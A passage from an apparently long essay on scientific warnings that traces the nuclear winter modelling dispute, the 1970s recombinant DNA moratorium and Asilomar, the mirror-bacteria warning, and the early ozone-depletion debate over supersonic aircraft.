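Estimates of famine deaths are far higher. Lili Xia of Rutgers and her colleagues (2022) used models of crops, livestock and fisheries to estimate how the cooling would affect food supplies. In the worst case, a war that produces 150 Tg of soot, some 5 billion people could die, as Witze reported in *Nuclear war between two nations could spark global famine*. That figure assumes that countries stop trading food, so it depends on what governments would do as well as on the cooling.

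All these studies assumed a quantity of soot and its height in the atmosphere. Agreement among several models about the cooling from 5 or 150 Tg of soot supports the climate calculation, but it does not show whether a war would put that much soot at that height.

### One war, two answers

In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, tried to calculate the fire as well as the effect on the climate. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner and colleagues) used the same India–Pakistan war and climate model as *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss* (Michael Mills and colleagues, 2014). The earlier study had found the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years, but the Los Alamos team found no nuclear winter in any of its simulations.

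| | Mills and colleagues | Reisner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Soot | 5 Tg, estimated from population and fuel | About 3.7 Tg, from a simulated fire |
| Type of fire | Assumed firestorm | Simulated mass fire in a suburb |
| Starting height of the soot | 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| First weeks | 60 to 70 per cent reaches the stratosphere | Most rains out within two months |
| Time for the soot to fall to 37 per cent | 8.7 years | 4.2 years |
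| Effect on climate | Severe, lasting more than two decades | Small, lasting up to five years |

As a cross-check in the Los Alamos paper, Reisner's team ran the climate model with 5 Tg of soot at the height Mills had chosen. The simulated climate cooled about as much as in the earlier studies, so the two groups agree about the effect of soot once it is high enough in the atmosphere.

They also roughly agree on how much soot the fires would make, but they differ more on how much would stay up. In Mills's simulation, 3 to 3.5 Tg reached the stratosphere within a couple of weeks. In the Los Alamos simulation, according to Hess, most of the soot stayed below 9 kilometres, where rain removed 78 per cent within two months. If that share applied to the whole cloud, about 0.8 Tg would remain, a quarter of what reached the stratosphere in Mills's simulation.

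The soot totals are similar, but the fires are very different. The Los Alamos team simulated a suburb of Atlanta, which has far less to burn than a city centre, but assumed that all the carbon in the burned fuel became soot. The National Research Council had estimated that 1 to 6 per cent of burned material becomes smoke. Reisner and colleagues called their assumption an upper bound, which is true of the quantity of soot from a given fire. But a fire with little fuel also gives off little heat to lift the soot, and assuming more soot doesn't make up for that.

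### The argument over fuel and firestorms

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied in 2019 that the Los Alamos team had simulated the wrong kind of fire. The mass fires of the Second World War suggest that a firestorm needs at least 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre, light winds, and about half the buildings in the area burning at once. Robock's group calculated that the Atlanta suburb in the Los Alamos simulation had only 0.14 grams per square centimetre. Hamburg, where bombing caused a firestorm in 1943, had 12 to 47 grams of wooden fuel per square centimetre. The Rutgers group estimated that all the Indian and Pakistani cities in the earlier studies had more than ten times as much fuel as the Atlanta suburb.

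Hess says the team chose Atlanta because it had good data on the city's buildings and vegetation, and because a nuclear weapons laboratory was reluctant to name a foreign city as a target.

In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), Reisner and colleagues agreed that their simulation had not produced a firestorm. They reran it with 4 grams of fuel per square centimetre and then with about 72, and still found little soot high in the atmosphere. They also argued that firestorms are unlikely in South Asian cities because most of the buildings there are concrete. They expected the blast to knock down buildings near the centre and bury the flammable material, leaving smouldering rubble surrounded by fire.

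Robock's side was right about the first simulation, since a suburb doesn't represent a dense city well. The point about rubble is harder to dismiss. Hiroshima, which had a firestorm, was built largely of wood. Nagasaki had no firestorm, probably because of its hills. Since only one of the two atomic bombings caused a firestorm, nobody can be confident that 100 bombs would start 100 of them. Mills's group treated firestorms as the worst case, but news reports of the cooling seldom mention that.

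The two sides also disagreed about how long to run the simulation. The Los Alamos team simulated 40 minutes of fire, whereas the great fires of the Second World War burned for many hours. Reisner and colleagues answered that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere leaves the fire early.

Robock's group had a stronger objection about moisture. When damp air rises in a plume, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which pushes the plume higher. The simulated atmosphere at Los Alamos was dry, and Reisner's team conceded that this question needed more research. In *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere*, Tarshish and Romps (2022) calculated that a dry plume could rise that far only if it was at least 60 °C warmer than the surrounding air at the top of the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Their simulated dry firestorms fell short by a factor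 of two or more, but moist ones reached the stratosphere.

This may explain why adding fuel made so little difference at Los Alamos. It doesn't prove that the Rutgers group is right, because condensation also makes rain, which washes out soot. The amount of soot that rain would remove from such a plume is one of the least certain numbers in the calculation.

There is some evidence from real fires that smoke can rise into the stratosphere. As Robock's group pointed out, smoke from wildfires in British Columbia did so in 2017, although smoke from the Kuwait oil fires had not. But wildfires supply little soot. The Australian fires of 2019 put about 0.9 Tg of smoke into the stratosphere, of which 2.5 per cent was black carbon. The India–Pakistan studies used 5 Tg of soot, more than 200 times as much.

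### The Livermore result

Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore tried the calculation next. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), they simulated individual plumes with a weather model, then used the soot results in a climate model.

The Livermore team estimated that fires in dense cities would cool the globe by 1 to 1.5 °C, up to three times the effect of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, according to ZME Science. Suburban fires would cause little or no cooling. The soot would affect sunlight for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. The team's estimates were therefore close to the Rutgers group's for the depth of the cooling and closer to Los Alamos's for its duration.

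Their result also explains much of the disagreement. They got roughly the Los Alamos answer when the target was a suburb and something like the Rutgers answer when it was a dense city. A good survey of the combustible material in Indian and Pakistani cities would therefore settle more than another climate model could, though it would leave the question of rubble open.

### The National Academies review

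In June 2025 the National Academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, the study that Congress had ordered in its defence act for 2021. The committee proposed four wars for researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. In 1985 the National Research Council had considered 25,100 detonations. Arsenals are smaller now, and the committee also thought that a country would probably use about half its weapons and keep the rest in reserve.

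The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say how cold any of the four wars would make the world, so it provided no new official estimate to compare with the one from 1985. It also left out radioactive fallout, which was not part of its task.

It did say where the knowledge is better and where it is worse. The committee called the ability to simulate the climate "relatively robust" and rated the understanding of fires, ecosystems and human behaviour well below it. For each weak part of the chain it recommended research:

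- **Fuel.** Nobody has good inventories of what would burn in cities and suburbs, and old urban fires may be poor guides to modern buildings. The committee wanted government agencies to map urban fuel together.
- **Fire.** Existing models handle rubble, humidity and terrain badly, so the committee asked for better models and for experiments.
- **Smoke.** The share of black carbon is very uncertain. The committee recommended measuring the smoke from burning buildings and from the edges of towns.
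- **Height and rain.** It asked climate modellers to stop relying on a single assumed height for the soot and to try a wide range, and asked plume modellers to include moisture and clouds.
- **Food.** Most research on crops and climate concerns gradual warming. The committee wanted studies of sudden cooling, including its effects on trade and food stocks.

Above all, it recommended that different groups simulate the same war scenarios and compare their results, as climate scientists have long done for global warming. So far most groups have chosen their own scenarios, which makes it hard to tell whether their results differ because of the models or because of the assumptions about soot.

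The 1985 committee had worried about the same early steps, and forty years of progress in climate modelling have done little for them.

### Do the results follow the employer?

Andrew Ross, a doctoral candidate in history at Georgetown University, doubts that scientific uncertainty alone explains the dispute. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025), he argues that results have tracked where scientists work since the 1980s. Those at universities and civilian laboratories have generally found severe effects, while those at Los Alamos and Livermore have generally played them down. In his view, the weapons laboratories would benefit from a strategy that keeps open the option of striking first. That strategy looks much worse if smoke from a successful attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests.

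Ross also complains that the laboratories' scientists do not work with their university colleagues, whom they call "the nuclear winter community". He doesn't claim that the university scientists are neutral, and he accepts that criticism of their findings can be fair.

The pattern he describes is real but holds only loosely. Livermore fits it badly, because its internal 1983 study broadly agreed with TTAPS and Wagman's team there found substantial cooling from dense cities. Thompson and Schneider, who did most to popularise "nuclear autumn", worked at a civilian research centre.

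*Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war* (Cheung, Kushner and colleagues, 2025), a study from two Canadian universities, also goes against the pattern. It simulated 12 to 24 Tg of soot from a war between the United States and Russia. With 12 Tg, the world was about 0.4 °C warmer than normal in the first summer and only about 0.2 °C colder in years 6 to 15. With less than half as much soot, Robock's group had found more cooling than that after a decade. In the Canadian model, more than two thirds of the soot was gone within a year, compared with less than a third in most earlier work.

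This counterexample is shaky, however. Robock reviewed *Unexpected land-surface warming* under his own name and asked for major revisions because the paper had not explained the warming or the rapid loss of soot. He has a stake in the answer, but a second, anonymous referee also wanted a better explanation and doubted that three runs were enough for most of the cases. The authors replied to both in April 2026. The paper had already suggested possible reasons for the soot's short lifetime, including less concentrated soot and differences between models in how particles clump together and settle.

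Other university researchers got results much closer to Robock's. *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe* (Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues, 2026) used a British climate model to simulate 5 Tg of soot from a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. The Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, Russia by about 5 °C and the United States by about 4 °C, and the effects lasted about six years. The simulation began with the soot already in the stratosphere, so it did not address the hardest question, which is whether the soot would get there. Still, the gap between the British and Canadian results suggests that even the climate step is less settled than the National Academies committee implied.

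Motive is hard to prove from any of this. The choice of the Atlanta suburb is the best evidence that an institution shaped a result. The Los Alamos scientists may not have wanted to make nuclear war look safer, but their employer's business made it awkward to simulate an Indian or Pakistani city, and the suburb they used instead produced a weaker fire. If Ross is even partly right, the National Academies' plan is flawed because it asks the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees both weapons laboratories, to convene the experts on war scenarios and coordinate the work on urban fuel. Publishing the fuel maps would help by letting university groups test them.

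### Damage to the ozone layer

Crutzen and Birks began studying smoke in 1982 after their model showed no significant loss of ozone. More recent simulations have shown large losses caused by soot, which absorbs sunlight and heats the stratosphere, speeding up the reactions that destroy ozone. In a 2008 simulation of the India–Pakistan war, up to 70 per cent of the ozone disappeared over high northern latitudes and up to 45 per cent over the middle latitudes, according to Scientific American. Mills and colleagues later calculated losses of 20 to 50 per cent over populated areas.

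The latest results suggest that a war's location matters as much as its size. *Tropical Small-Scale Nuclear War Fire Emissions Cause Greater Ozone Depletion* (Zhuo, Pausata and colleagues, 2026) compared 5 Tg of soot from a war between India and Pakistan with 16 Tg from one between the United States and Russia. The smaller war would destroy about 12 per cent of the world's ozone, roughly as much as the larger one, because air rises more strongly in the tropics and would carry the soot higher, where it would stay longer and spread further. Zhuo's team also included organic particles, which many earlier studies left out, and found that they increased the loss.

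Le Page (2026) reported the work in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*. A 12 per cent global loss of ozone is well short of destruction, but the model also showed ultraviolet light rising by up to 30 per cent even in parts of the tropics, enough to harm people and crops. Zhuo's team presented the results at a conference in May, and other groups have yet to test them with the same emissions. Like the temperature estimates, the ozone estimates depend on how high the soot rises. The modellers placed it between roughly 9 and 13.5 kilometres up, and most of the damage would not happen if it never got that high.

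### The debate in late 2026

Toon is still giving the warning. According to the abstract for his lecture at Stanford University on 13 October 2026, in CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), famine and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, "approaching the population of the planet". That is well above the 5 billion deaths in Xia's worst case. The abstract also lists unknowns, from likely targets and fuel to rainout and harvests, including the smoke from burning buildings, which nobody has measured. Toon complains that no federal agency has set up a research programme, despite the National Academies' advice.

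Other scientists are trying to bring existing findings to governments' attention. Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, published a collection of papers, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), on 3 November after a workshop in Stockholm. Its introduction presents the papers as a way to connect science with policy, with particular attention to the Nordic countries.

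The next official assessment is due in 2027 from an independent scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which the UN General Assembly set up in December 2024. It will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988. According to Ross, China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained. The panel can compare the evidence from Rutgers, Los Alamos and Livermore, but unless someone first collects better data on urban fires, it will lack the same data as the 2025 committee did.

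### What is left of the 1983 claim

The basic physics of the TTAPS warning has held up well. Enough soot high in the atmosphere would darken and cool the ground, and countries far from the fighting would suffer. TTAPS was too optimistic about how long the deep cold would last. It predicted months, while most recent models show years, because the soot rises much further than could be calculated at the time.

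The newer simulations do not support other claims, including the sharp threshold and Sagan's statement that a small war could cause almost as much cooling as a large one. In these simulations, cooling increases with the amount of soot, though not in strict proportion. In Robock's runs, 5 Tg of soot produced about a sixth of the cooling that 150 Tg did. Freezing summers across whole continents now appear mainly in the 150 Tg case. Even Xia's worst famine would leave some 3 billion people alive, so human extinction remains a possibility that nobody has calculated, as it was in 1983.

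Whether a real war would cause a nuclear winter still depends on how much fuel burns and how high the soot rises. In 1990 Turco and his colleagues estimated that a full war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact would produce 20 to 290 Tg of soot, and today's arsenals are smaller. By the Rutgers group's calculations, even 20 Tg would cool the world by more than 2 °C, but Cheung's model gives much less cooling, and the Los Alamos team would expect rain to remove much of the soot first. A scientist can fairly say on this evidence that a nuclear war could cause a global famine by cooling the Earth, but nobody knows enough to say flatly, as Sagan did, that most of the survivors would starve.

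## Recombinant DNA: a warning whose authors later withdrew it

Researchers have argued about nuclear winter for more than forty years, partly because they can't burn a city to measure the smoke. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 changed their minds within about four years. Unlike Sagan, they could test the danger directly, by putting a dangerous gene into a bacterium and giving the bacterium to mice.

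### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

The warning grew out of an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, decided not to finish. In 1971 his group planned to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg wanted to know whether the virus could carry genes into animal cells. His student Janet Mertz wondered whether *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut, would copy the virus's DNA.

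That June, Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg was indignant, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), but he consulted other scientists and in the autumn put off inserting the virus into *E. coli*. In 1972 his group made the hybrid DNA, the first ever created, but did not put it into the bacterium.

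Berg's method was slow and difficult. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanley Cohen of Stanford soon found an easier one, using an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, so that any two pieces cut this way will join. Boyer described the work in June 1973 at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. The meeting's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, made the request in a letter, which Science published that September, and warned of hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature". Edward Ziff, who had pressed for the discussion, told The Spectator (1973) that the risks were still hypothetical.

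The academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten others, including Boyer, Cohen and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of such research, to draw up guidelines, and called for an international meeting.

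The signatories warned that some hybrid molecules might prove dangerous, but they did not say that a disaster was likely. Berg and Singer (1995) recalled in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that everyone observed the moratorium, although many scientists disliked it.

### The feared epidemic

Most researchers used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which came from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s. They usually inserted new genes with plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another. Some scientists feared that a harmless gut bacterium would acquire a gene for a toxin, antibiotic resistance or cancer, and then spread.

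Several things would have to go wrong in turn. The bacterium would have to leave the laboratory, which was easy to imagine when scientists still sucked cultures into glass tubes by mouth, with only a cotton plug for protection. It would have to survive in someone's gut, or pass its new DNA to a bacterium that could. The foreign gene would have to work there or, if it came from a tumour virus, get into human cells. To cause an epidemic, the bacterium would also have to spread from person to person.

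The scientists who issued the warning were leaders in molecular biology, so they were well placed to judge how genes behave inside a bacterium. But they did not yet know that many animal genes contain interruptions, which biologists discovered only in 1977. An animal cell edits these out but a bacterium generally cannot, so an animal gene copied straight from the genome would often fail to work in *E. coli*.

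The questions about survival and spread were ones for bacteriologists and epidemiologists. Donald Fredrickson, who became director of the NIH in 1975, explained in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many molecular biologists had learned only the basics of handling dangerous microbes (Fredrickson 1991). Berg knew about tumour viruses from a sabbatical year in a virologist's laboratory, but he and most of his committee had not worked on epidemics.

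### Asilomar

The international meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg chose the roughly 150 participants, nearly all of them molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended the meeting on condition that they published nothing until it was over. The organisers limited the discussion to the safety of experiments, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people.

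On the second day a panel proposed elaborate rules for work with plasmids. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infections, asked which panel members had experience handling organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted they had too little. Anderson and a colleague, Williams Smith, also presented experimental evidence that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The panel's own report included reasons to think K-12 would not become dangerous, but Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to absorb them.

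The participants settled on two kinds of safeguard. Physical containment meant keeping organisms inside the laboratory, with stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The later NIH rules set four levels of laboratory, the strictest with airlocks, special ventilation and protective clothing. Biological containment, which the British molecular biologist Sydney Brenner championed, meant weakening the bacteria or the carriers of the new DNA so that they would die if they escaped. For some experiments the NIH later required a host so weak that no more than one cell in 100 million would preserve the new DNA outside the laboratory. An accident would do harm only if both safeguards failed.

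On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, and that the government would probably step in if they did not regulate themselves. The organisers worked through the night on a statement. In the morning the participants agreed that research should resume with safeguards, and that some experiments should wait.

Only four or five people voted against the statement as a whole, among them Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. Watson had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the moratorium without the detailed restrictions the panel had proposed. Lederberg feared that the recommendations would become law. Cohen objected to voting on a text whose wording he had not seen. He later said that people at the meeting were afraid to disagree, which would mean that there was less agreement than the vote suggested.

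The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day. On 23 June 1976, the NIH issued full guidelines for the researchers it funded.

### Protests from both sides

Many people outside the meeting thought the scientists had been too lenient. Erwin Chargaff, a biochemist whose work had helped Watson and Francis Crick work out the structure of DNA, wrote in 1976 that nobody could call back a new form of life. He also saw a conflict of interest in letting the NIH regulate research that it paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Robert Sinsheimer, head of biology at the California Institute of Technology, worried that scientists were crossing a natural barrier between bacteria and higher organisms, with unknown effects on evolution. George Wald, a Harvard biologist with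 a Nobel Prize for research on vision, opposed the work in public, though his field was at least as far from infectious disease as Berg's. There were famous biologists on both sides, so their eminence was little help to a listener.

Other critics cared more about who was deciding. In an open letter to the Asilomar meeting, the activist group Science for the People argued that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely without the public. Some signatories were bacterial geneticists themselves. The group's *Dealing With Experts* later pointed out that researchers stood to gain publications, appointments and esteem, so the balance of benefits and risks could be different for them than for most working people. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers at Asilomar, told the scientists that weighing risks against benefits was "a social decision".

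The dispute reached local politics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked whether the scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. The city council held its first hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines, and two weeks later it voted for a three-month moratorium and a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. The board visited laboratories, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony and watched Wald debate David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers. Cambridge took the board's advice and allowed the research under a local law that largely followed the NIH rules.

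After months of study, a group of ordinary residents came to nearly the same conclusion as the experts, which counts against the belief of some scientists that the public could not handle the question.

Congress considered at least a dozen bills, one of which would have punished violations with fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment. Berg, who had started the moratorium, now travelled the country arguing against laws to control the research. None of the bills in the 1977–78 Congress reached a floor vote (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

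### The evidence that changed minds

The decisive advice came from specialists in infection, few of whom had been at Asilomar. In June 1977 the NIH held a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what scientists knew about the bacteria. The specialists concluded that K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. After half a century in laboratories it was poor at living in the human gut, and a bacterium needs many traits working together to cause an epidemic, so a single piece of foreign DNA would not be enough. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson wrote that the people who drafted the 1976 rules would surely have brought in infection specialists earlier if they could have started again.

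Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH tested the fear about tumour viruses directly. They chose polyoma, which causes tumours in rodents and infects mice so easily that even a tiny amount leaves antibodies in the blood. This made it good for detecting whether bacteria could pass on a virus's DNA. Working in a maximum-security laboratory, their team inserted the complete polyoma DNA into *E. coli*, gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and checked the animals' blood for signs of infection. An opponent sued in May 1977 to block the study, but a federal court let it go ahead in March 1978.

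The researchers published their main results in Science in March 1979. Live bacteria carrying the virus's DNA in plasmids did not infect the mice. Purified hybrid DNA with one copy of the viral DNA infected them only if the team first cut the viral part free. Hybrid DNA with two copies joined end to end could infect mice when injected, either on its own or inside a bacterial virus, though far less readily than polyoma itself.

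Critics emphasized this exception because it showed that the new techniques could create another route of infection, at least by injection. The experiment also covered only one virus and did not test toxins or resistance to antibiotics. Still, the researchers had picked a highly infectious virus, and putting its DNA into bacteria had made it much less dangerous. That was strong evidence against the fear that had stopped Berg in 1971.

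Biologists were also finding that species exchange genes in nature more often than they had supposed. In 1977 Cohen and Shing Chang reported that the enzyme used to make recombinant DNA could cut and rejoin DNA inside living bacteria. This weakened Sinsheimer's argument about a natural barrier and made the laboratory hybrids seem less alien. It did not prove that every hybrid was safe, since nature also produces dangerous microbes.

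In February 1978 Berg drafted a letter to replace the one from 1974. He wrote that more than 250 studies had given "no indication of harm to humans or the environment" and that the signatories' assessment had changed strikingly as a result. He never published it, because the bills in Congress were already losing support. Berg had an interest in calling his field safe while legislators were threatening to regulate it. But the experts on infection had reached the same conclusion the summer before, and the polyoma results supported it a year later.

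### Loosening the rules

The NIH guidelines changed more slowly than the scientists' views. Fredrickson thought the rules needed revision within six months, but they included no procedure for revising them. They stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years while officials held hearings and dealt with lawsuits.

| Date | Change in the NIH guidelines |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | Many experiments become exempt, others need less containment, and a procedure for further changes takes effect |
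| January 1980 | Requirements fall for much of the work with K-12, the host in about 80 per cent of studies |
| July 1981 | Research with K-12 becomes exempt |
| April 1982 | Most remaining controls become lighter, but the rules stay mandatory for institutions with NIH funding |

The Falmouth review came early enough to shape the first of these revisions. The polyoma results were published after that revision, so they could help to justify only the later ones. In 1981 Baltimore and the scientist Allan Campbell proposed making the guidelines voluntary. *Distillations* writes that the guidelines became voluntary that year, but Johnson's 1982 account shows that the NIH decided against it.

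### Was the caution worth it?

In 1995, twenty years after Asilomar, Berg and Singer wrote that some scientists had argued from the start that the experiments posed no risk, and that the "overwhelming assessment today" was that these scientists had been right. Researchers had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. Berg and Singer still defended what they had done, because in 1975 there was little evidence either way, and the rules could be loosened as evidence came in. They also thought scientists had earned public trust and avoided restrictive national laws.

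The claim about laws is only partly convincing. The warning had helped to provoke the bills, so the scientists who issued it deserve limited credit for defeating them. But if they had kept quiet, someone else might have raised the alarm, and they would then have had less standing to argue against a strict law.

Watson thought the whole affair had been a mistake. In 1977 he called it "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. He was right that the danger was overblown, but he had complained at Asilomar that nobody could measure the risks, so he had little reason to be sure they were small. Anderson's criticism was better founded, because he had relevant evidence about the bacteria.

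*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace 2015), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned about risks from AI, is the most detailed attempt to judge the precautions. Katja Grace found no proof that the world had come close to disaster, and no argument for safety strong enough that the scientists should have seen it at the time. Scientists still disagreed about whether their predecessors should have known better.

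Grace also asks whether the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. They would probably have helped, but the weakened bacteria were hardier than their makers believed. Halving the number of escapes also helps much less when one escape is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a microbe that could destroy civilisation got out about once a month, halving the rate would delay the catastrophe by only about a month.

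She also doubts that the scientists would have given up their research for good if the evidence had looked worse. Many wanted to continue their experiments and keep regulators out, and they tended to think their own work was safe even when they worried about other people's. Asilomar therefore showed that scientists would accept a pause of some months, a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a promising technology.

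The delay seems to have been modest. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH advisory committee, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that Asilomar and the committee set the research back by two or three years at most. Grace counts a lasting improvement in laboratory safety as a benefit, especially among newcomers who had never learned to handle microbes. She also reports that Baltimore thought worry about engineered weapons had probably distracted people from natural germs, which were likely to be more effective weapons.

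The absence of harm cannot settle the argument, as a rough calculation shows. If the chance of an epidemic that killed a million people had been one in a thousand, the expected toll would have been 1,000 deaths, even though by far the most likely outcome was none. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would have expected a single death, and might well have thought the risk too small to justify the three years. Nobody in 1975 had the evidence to choose between those figures.

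The scientists who issued the warning kept their reputations after withdrawing it. Berg won a Nobel Prize in October 1980, on the day that shares in Boyer's biotechnology company, Genentech, went on sale and doubled in value. Baltimore had won his in 1975. Sagan's reputation suffered more, although the basic physics of his nuclear winter warning has held up better. Berg's group had warned about its own experiments, given up some of them, and changed its assessment when the evidence changed, which made it harder to accuse its members of seeking attention.

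The meeting became a model for other fields, and in 2017 AI researchers met at the same site to discuss their own technology. About 300 people gathered there for its fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, and the organisers deliberately invited young researchers from around the world. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan said that the original format had suited a tiny field, but that researchers alone should no longer decide how science moves forward (Michigan Public, *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain*, 2025). The tools are now cheap and widespread, so a few laboratories could not pause the work by agreement. Some researchers also want to release engineered microbes, for example to repair cracks in concrete, and sealed rooms cannot contain microbes that are meant to live outdoors.

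Baltimore still thought things would have been much worse if the scientists had not acted. He may have been right about the politics, but there is no biological evidence that they prevented an epidemic.

### Mirror bacteria

Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who attended the anniversary meeting, had recently helped to issue a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody had yet made. On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, published an article in Science and a 299-page technical report calling for a halt to efforts to create them, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*.

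Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA twists to the right. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might miss it. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might also be unable to attack it.

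Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reproduces a passage in which the scientists wrote that they could not rule out a mirror bacterium that "acts as an invasive species across many ecosystems" and kills a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. That claim is as weak as the one Ehrlich and his colleagues made about human extinction in 1983, but the mirror-life group explained much more fully how the harm might occur.

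The group also covered more of the relevant fields than Berg's committee did. It included immunologists such as Ruslan Medzhitov of Yale. AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, quotes him as saying that an escape could devastate the world. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that some members had worked towards mirror life themselves before deciding against it, so, like Berg, they were giving up research of their own.

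They also spoke earlier in the technology's development. Berg's group tried to stop experiments that any competent laboratory could soon do, whereas some scientists think mirror life is more than ten years away, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). In his *Opening remarks* (2025) to a National Academies workshop, James Smith of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund traced the idea that such organisms might resist attack by normal life to a 1992 letter in *Science*.

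The hardest difference to overcome is that no mirror bacterium exists to test. For the polyoma experiment, Rowe and Martin could use an existing mouse virus in a sealed laboratory. Researchers can study how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, but they would have to build a whole mirror bacterium to see how it behaves. The warning may therefore remain untested as long as people heed it and don't build one.

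So far the response has been mostly favourable. According to ECOticias, scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and later in Manchester, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund such work. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues), published in 2026 by the research organisation RAND, urges the United States to start work on laws and treaties now, because both take a long time. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror organisms.

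Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that almost everyone agrees about the organisms themselves. Scientists disagree more about where the research leading up to them should stop. Making mirror molecules could lead to better medicines and is not the same as making a living cell, but some of the same techniques could bring a cell closer. A ban on the final step would hold back little research today, while restricting the earlier work would mean giving up some useful research, as the 1974 moratorium did.

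## The ozone layer: a warning that observation overtook

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their warning about CFCs in June 1974, a few weeks before Berg's letter on recombinant DNA. Ten years later this warning also seemed less serious, because the official estimate of ozone loss had fallen to a few per cent. Then in 1985 British scientists reported that about a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring.

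Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause skin cancer and damage crops. The first public argument about whether people could destroy it was about aircraft.

### The supersonic aircraft dispute

In 1970 the American government was paying Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner, and planners imagined a fleet of about 500 flying in the stratosphere. James McDonald, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Arizona, told a congressional committee in March 1971 that water vapour from the exhaust would thin the ozone and cause thousands of extra skin cancers a year. Committee members ridiculed him for studying reports of unidentified flying objects and taking some of them seriously. He died by suicide that June. His marriage was also breaking up, and nobody can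 say how much the ridicule contributed.

McDonald's views on UFOs had no bearing on his calculation, which the committee could have asked other atmospheric scientists to check. A listener may reasonably consider a speaker's judgement on other subjects when there is no way to check the argument itself. Later researchers thought water vapour mattered less than McDonald had supposed, but they kept his link between ozone loss and skin cancer.

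Nitrogen oxides in the exhaust were a more serious concern. In 1970 Paul Crutzen, who later drew attention to the smoke from nuclear war, showed that these gases destroy ozone as catalysts, so they emerge from the reaction unchanged and can repeat it. Crutzen had trained as a civil engineer and entered meteorology as a computer programmer. Harold Johnston, a chemist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent much of his career measuring how fast nitrogen oxides react. In August 1971 he calculated in Science that the fleet could cut the ozone shield by about half. He knew the reactions as well as anyone, but he had to make rough assumptions about how air moves in the stratosphere.

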